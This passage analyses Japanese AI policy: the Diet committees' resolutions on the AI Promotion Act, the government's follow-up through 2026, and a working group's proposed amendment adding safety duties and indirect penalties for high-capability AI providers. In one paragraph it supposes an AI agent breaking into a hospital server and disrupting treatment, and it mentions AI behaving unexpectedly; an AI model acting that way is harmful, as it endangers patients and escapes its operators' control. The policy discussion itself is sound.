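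Points 1 and 4 deal with two of the CDP's complaints, that the bill left out human-centred AI and deepfake pornography. In point 1 the committee made respect for human dignity a precondition for developing and using AI. It also asked the government to promote research on alignment, which it described as making AI act in line with human ethics, values and purposes. In point 4 it asked for strict enforcement of existing laws against sexual deepfakes, especially those made from images of children, protection for victims, and more requests to websites to delete illegal material. The resolution does not mention military AI.

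Some AI companies already file reports under the voluntary reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process. In point 10 of its resolution, the committee asked the government to use these reports as much as possible when applying reporting duties under Japanese law, so that companies would not have to do the same work twice.

In Point 9, the committee likewise asked officials to protect trade secrets and avoid heavy burdens or demands for disclosure when they investigate, guide or advise companies. But it also asked the government to consider effective measures against companies that do not follow guidance on matters that could pose serious risks. These requests are compatible if officials ask little of most companies and reserve compulsion for serious cases. They are harder to reconcile within a single investigation, because the records needed to judge whether a model is safe may also be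 trade secrets.

Point 14 is about regulation. If new risks emerge that existing laws and guidelines cannot easily handle, the government should consider its options, including a risk-based approach (regulation whose strictness rises with the risk). This condition is stricter than the one in point 9, which covers serious risks that might arise, because point 14 applies only after a risk has emerged.

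### "Consider" and "do"

The committee wrote some of the fifteen points as plain instructions, such as telling the government to set up an expert body soon (point 13). Where a request might lead to new powers or new law, it used weaker wording, asking the government to consider the matter and then take any measures found necessary.

| Point | The government should do | The government should consider |
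|---|---|---|
| 4: sexual deepfakes | Enforce existing laws, protect victims, ask sites to delete illegal material | How to make these measures more effective |
| 9: dealings with companies | Protect trade secrets, avoid heavy burdens | Effective measures against companies that ignore guidance on serious risks |
| 14: new risks | Keep gathering the latest knowledge | Risk-based regulation, if existing rules cannot cope |
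| 15: intellectual property and publicity rights | No separate instruction | How to respond to infringements, with new legislation if necessary |

The government could comply with points 9 and 14 by studying penalties and deciding that Japan does not need them. The resolution also sets no deadlines.

### The upper house's version

The upper-house Cabinet Committee adopted a twenty-point resolution, taking most of the text from the lower house's. It added requests to study AI's effects on jobs and to plan data centres around the electricity supply and the interests of local residents. It asked the government to make it easier for deepfake victims to file criminal complaints, and called for particular care to protect holders of intellectual property rights.

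The most important difference concerns enforcement. The upper-house committee kept the request for light burdens as a separate point. In another point, it asked the government to consider effective measures for dealing with foreign companies and with companies that do not follow guidance. It did not limit this request to serious risks. The lower house had not singled out foreign companies when it requested such measures. The upper-house committee also wanted a system to detect accidents, or signs of them, early.

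### What the government did by summer 2026

The government carried out point 13 quickly. The AI Strategy Headquarters first met on 12 September 2025, less than two weeks after the Act took full effect, and its expert panel met on 19 September, according to Cabinet Office minutes. The lower-house committee had asked for members who understood the ethical, legal and social problems of AI. The panel included Ikegai Naoto, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University, the lawyers Okada Jun and Fukuoka Shinnosuke, and Ema Arisa of the University of Tokyo. Ema spoke about dignity and bias, and called for an open debate on military AI, saying Japan had not discussed it enough.

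Point 13 may have changed little, though. Many of the members had sat on the panels that prepared the bill, and they chose Matsuo Yutaka as chair again. The government would probably have wanted such a panel even if the committee had not asked for one.

The cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025. Kiuchi had told the panel in September that the government would revise the plan at least once a year for the time being, which fits the request for constant review in point 11. On 19 December, four days before the cabinet adopted the plan, Prime Minister Takaichi asked for a fuller version by summer 2026, with investment targets and proposals for institutional reform, according to a Cabinet Office briefing paper.

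The government published a draft of the revision in June 2026. In it, the government highlighted the growing risk of cyberattacks that use AI, with advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. The cabinet adopted the second plan on 14 July. The plan commits the government to an "active and constant review" of its AI rules, including the Act, as One Asia Lawyers Group pointed out. Point 11 of the resolution also uses "constant review" (*fudan no minaoshi*), but the phrase is common in Japanese official writing, so the overlap is weak evidence that the drafters had the resolution in mind.

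KeAi Publishing's *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it* summarises a review by Shuo Wang of Tsinghua University and Hiromi Yokoyama of the University of Tokyo. They found that personal use of generative AI in Japan had risen sharply since the Act passed, and that trial use within companies was approaching international levels. Small companies, however, were as far behind large ones in actual deployment as before. The Act may account for little of the rise, since AI products also improved a great deal over the same period.

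The government chose soft law to address transparency and the protection of intellectual property in generative AI. It drafted a code under which a company would follow each principle or explain why it did not. In comments on the draft, 新経済連盟 (2026), a business federation, asked which article of the Act the code was based on and what would count as an adequate explanation.

On 18 August 2026 a government expert panel approved draft principles for companies that develop or provide generative AI, apparently a result of the same work. The principles had no legal force and no penalties, and the Communist Party's newspaper, しんぶん赤旗, called the regulation "gutted" in *生成ＡＩ規制骨抜き* (2026). That is a reasonable complaint about their strength, but the government had not departed from the resolution's wording, because the committee had asked in point 15 for legislation only if it was necessary.

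### The proposed amendment

By spring 2026 the experts were discussing whether the Act's powers were strong enough. At the panel's 9 April meeting, Ikegai said that the state collected information under Article 16 on a voluntary basis and needed to make its guidance and advice more effective. Okada wanted the government to use its existing investigative powers more readily against malicious infringements, according to Cabinet Office minutes. Okada's approach needed no new law, but it depended on companies responding.

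The government began formal work on an amendment in October. On the 22nd, Chief Cabinet Secretary Kihara asked Furukawa Toshiharu, the minister for AI strategy, to review the Act and related laws and to strengthen the AI Safety Institute (AISI), according to the prime minister's office (首相官邸) web page *ＡＩ・デジタル改革推進会議* (2026). A seven-member working group under the expert panel first met on 28 October. Shishido Jōji, a professor at the University of Tokyo, chaired it, and its members included Ikegai and Okada.

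At the first meeting, members said that Article 16 worked in some cases but not in others, and that it might be time to require some disclosure by law, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). They also warned against using AI law to deal with every risk, and against rules so unclear that companies could not tell whether they were covered.

In its outline of 18 November, the working group cited some companies' failure to meet their duty to cooperate with government inquiries under Article 16 as a reason for going further. The group did not identify the companies or the inquiries, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026), which quotes the outline at length. It is therefore impossible to tell how serious the refusals were.

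#### Who would be covered

The working group proposed two tests. The first, based on capability, would apply the law to providers of AI that could play a central role in causing severe harm. The group had in mind cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and AI that behaves in unexpected ways and causes serious disruption. It wanted to consider exempting specialised services that pose little risk.

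Under the second test, foreign services would be covered if people in Japan used them "to a certain extent". This responds to a worry that the burden would fall on domestic providers if the law did not reach foreign ones. The worry came up at the working group's first meeting, and SB Intuitions, a Japanese AI developer, repeated it at the second.

People and companies that only use AI would not face penalties, according to IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), a Chinese news item relaying a report from Japan's Kyodo news agency. The working group was also reluctant to put the full duties on a company that builds a service on someone else's model if the provider already has to make that model safe.

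The capability threshold is still undecided. The working group looked at the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took at least 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, and at American state laws such as California's, which start at 10<sup>26</sup>. One objection at the first meeting was that the amount of computation needed would fall, so Japan should also measure what models can do to avoid missing a dangerous model trained with less computation. But companies would find a test of abilities harder to apply in advance, and the group also wanted companies to be able to tell whether the law covered them.

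The criterion of use in Japan also seems to exclude models that a company is testing but has not yet offered to the public. Members had pointed out that Japan's sector laws do not cover this stage either.

#### Duties and penalties

Covered providers would have to take measures to keep their AI safe. According to Kyodo, these include making models refuse questions about how to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and preventing AI from breaking into other companies' servers. Providers would have to report serious harm, and officials could demand further reports.

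If officials thought a provider's safety measures were inadequate, they would first recommend improvements. If the provider ignored the recommendation, officials could issue an order, and the provider would face a penalty if it disobeyed. The working group called these penalties "indirect" because they punish a company for defying the authorities, not for how it develops or uses AI.

Suppose a company's AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, breaks into a hospital's server and disrupts treatment. The company would have to report the incident, and it could face punishment if it refused to hand over records that officials demanded. Officials could also recommend stronger safeguards and, if the company did nothing, order it to install them. Under the original Act, they could only make requests and give advice.

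It is less clear what would happen if the company hid the accident. The working group listed penalties for breaking the reporting duty, which seems to cover failing to report an accident. But it also described its approach as punishing companies that do not respond to an official request. The bill will need to settle whether hiding an accident is an offence even if officials have not yet requested information.

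An indirect penalty is more lenient than a fine for unsafe AI, because a provider with poor safeguards could wait for officials to notice, comply with their recommendation and pay nothing. This gives companies a reason to cooperate after officials step in but a weaker reason to prevent harm beforehand. An idea raised at the first meeting was to consider emergency orders and direct penalties where public safety was at stake. The outline of 18 November rejected direct penalties for how companies develop or use AI.

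The working group also said that Japan did not need to change its basic policy of promoting AI. Wang and Yokoyama had warned that a law built around promotion could make later regulation harder. The outline partly supports their warning, since it keeps promotion as the starting point and treats compulsion as a narrow exception. But within eighteen months of the Act's passage, the government moved from having no penalties to planning them.

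#### What the amendment would leave alone

The working group considered it inappropriate to deal with all AI risks in one law. Existing laws and guidelines would continue to cover other problems. An image generator used to make sexual pictures of real people would thus probably fall outside the new duties, as would ordinary copyright disputes. If the operator of such a service ignored the government's questions, officials would be in much the same position as before. The amendment would do much to address points 9 and 14 of the lower house's resolution, but little to address points 4 and 15.

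#### How far the plan has got

Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) reports that an AI strategy panel set out the contents of a draft bill on 27 November 2026, and that the government aimed to finish the bill soon and submit it to the Diet. No bill had reached the Diet at that point. The outline of 18 November did not specify the type or size of the penalties, the capability threshold, a date for the bill, or how far AISI's role would grow.

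The size of the penalties will matter a great deal to large foreign providers. The working group's comparison showed maximum fines of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million for general-purpose models under the EU's law, but only $1 million under the American state laws.

Companies may still influence the details. When the working group heard from six companies on 11 November, Anthropic Japan called voluntary efforts insufficient and supported binding rules and government oversight for developers of the most advanced models. It also wanted reports under the Hiroshima process to count towards any legal reporting duty, much as the lower house had asked in point 10. Google opposed duties that apply before a product's release and wanted incident reports limited to cases such as actual serious damage in Japan. The outline includes protection for trade secrets and less duplicate paperwork, but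 its duty to take safety measures goes further than incident reporting.

### Whether the resolution led to the amendment

The amendment closely resembles what the committee had asked the government to consider. Point 9 was about companies that ignore guidance on serious risks, and the working group proposed penalties for companies that ignore officials on such risks. Point 14 was about new risks that existing rules could not handle, and the group limited new legal duties to areas where current law fell short.

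But the government had other reasons to act. The working group cited the laws in Europe and California, and growing concern since 2026 about AI-assisted cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and unexpected behaviour by AI. Jiji Press also cited the rise in cyberattacks as background, and reported that the government apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. The refusals under Article 16 also gave officials a practical reason to act.

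Pressure also came from within the LDP. In December 2025 its AI and Web3 subcommittee called in *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025) for a stronger AISI that could test advanced models before release and evaluate cybersecurity. The party later requested a study of penalties for companies that did not answer the government, a request close to what the working group proposed.

The government also did not need the resolution to reopen the Act, because the Act has its own review clause. 日本時事新聞 linked the working group's review to that clause and did not mention the resolution. The omission is only weak evidence, since a news report could easily leave out a committee's resolution from the year before.

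The timing also suggests that the resolution was not the main cause. To act on the committee's request, the government could have started a formal study of penalties soon after the Act passed. It set up the working group about seventeen months later, once more capable models had made cyberattacks a pressing concern. The resolution's wording allowed the government to consider penalties and decide against them, and it could have done so if those models had not appeared. The models would probably have led it to seek stronger powers even without the resolution.

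The resolution may still have made the change easier to defend. Ministers who had promoted a law without penalties could say that committees in both houses had asked them to consider stronger measures, and that point 14 already covered the kind of risk that now worried them.
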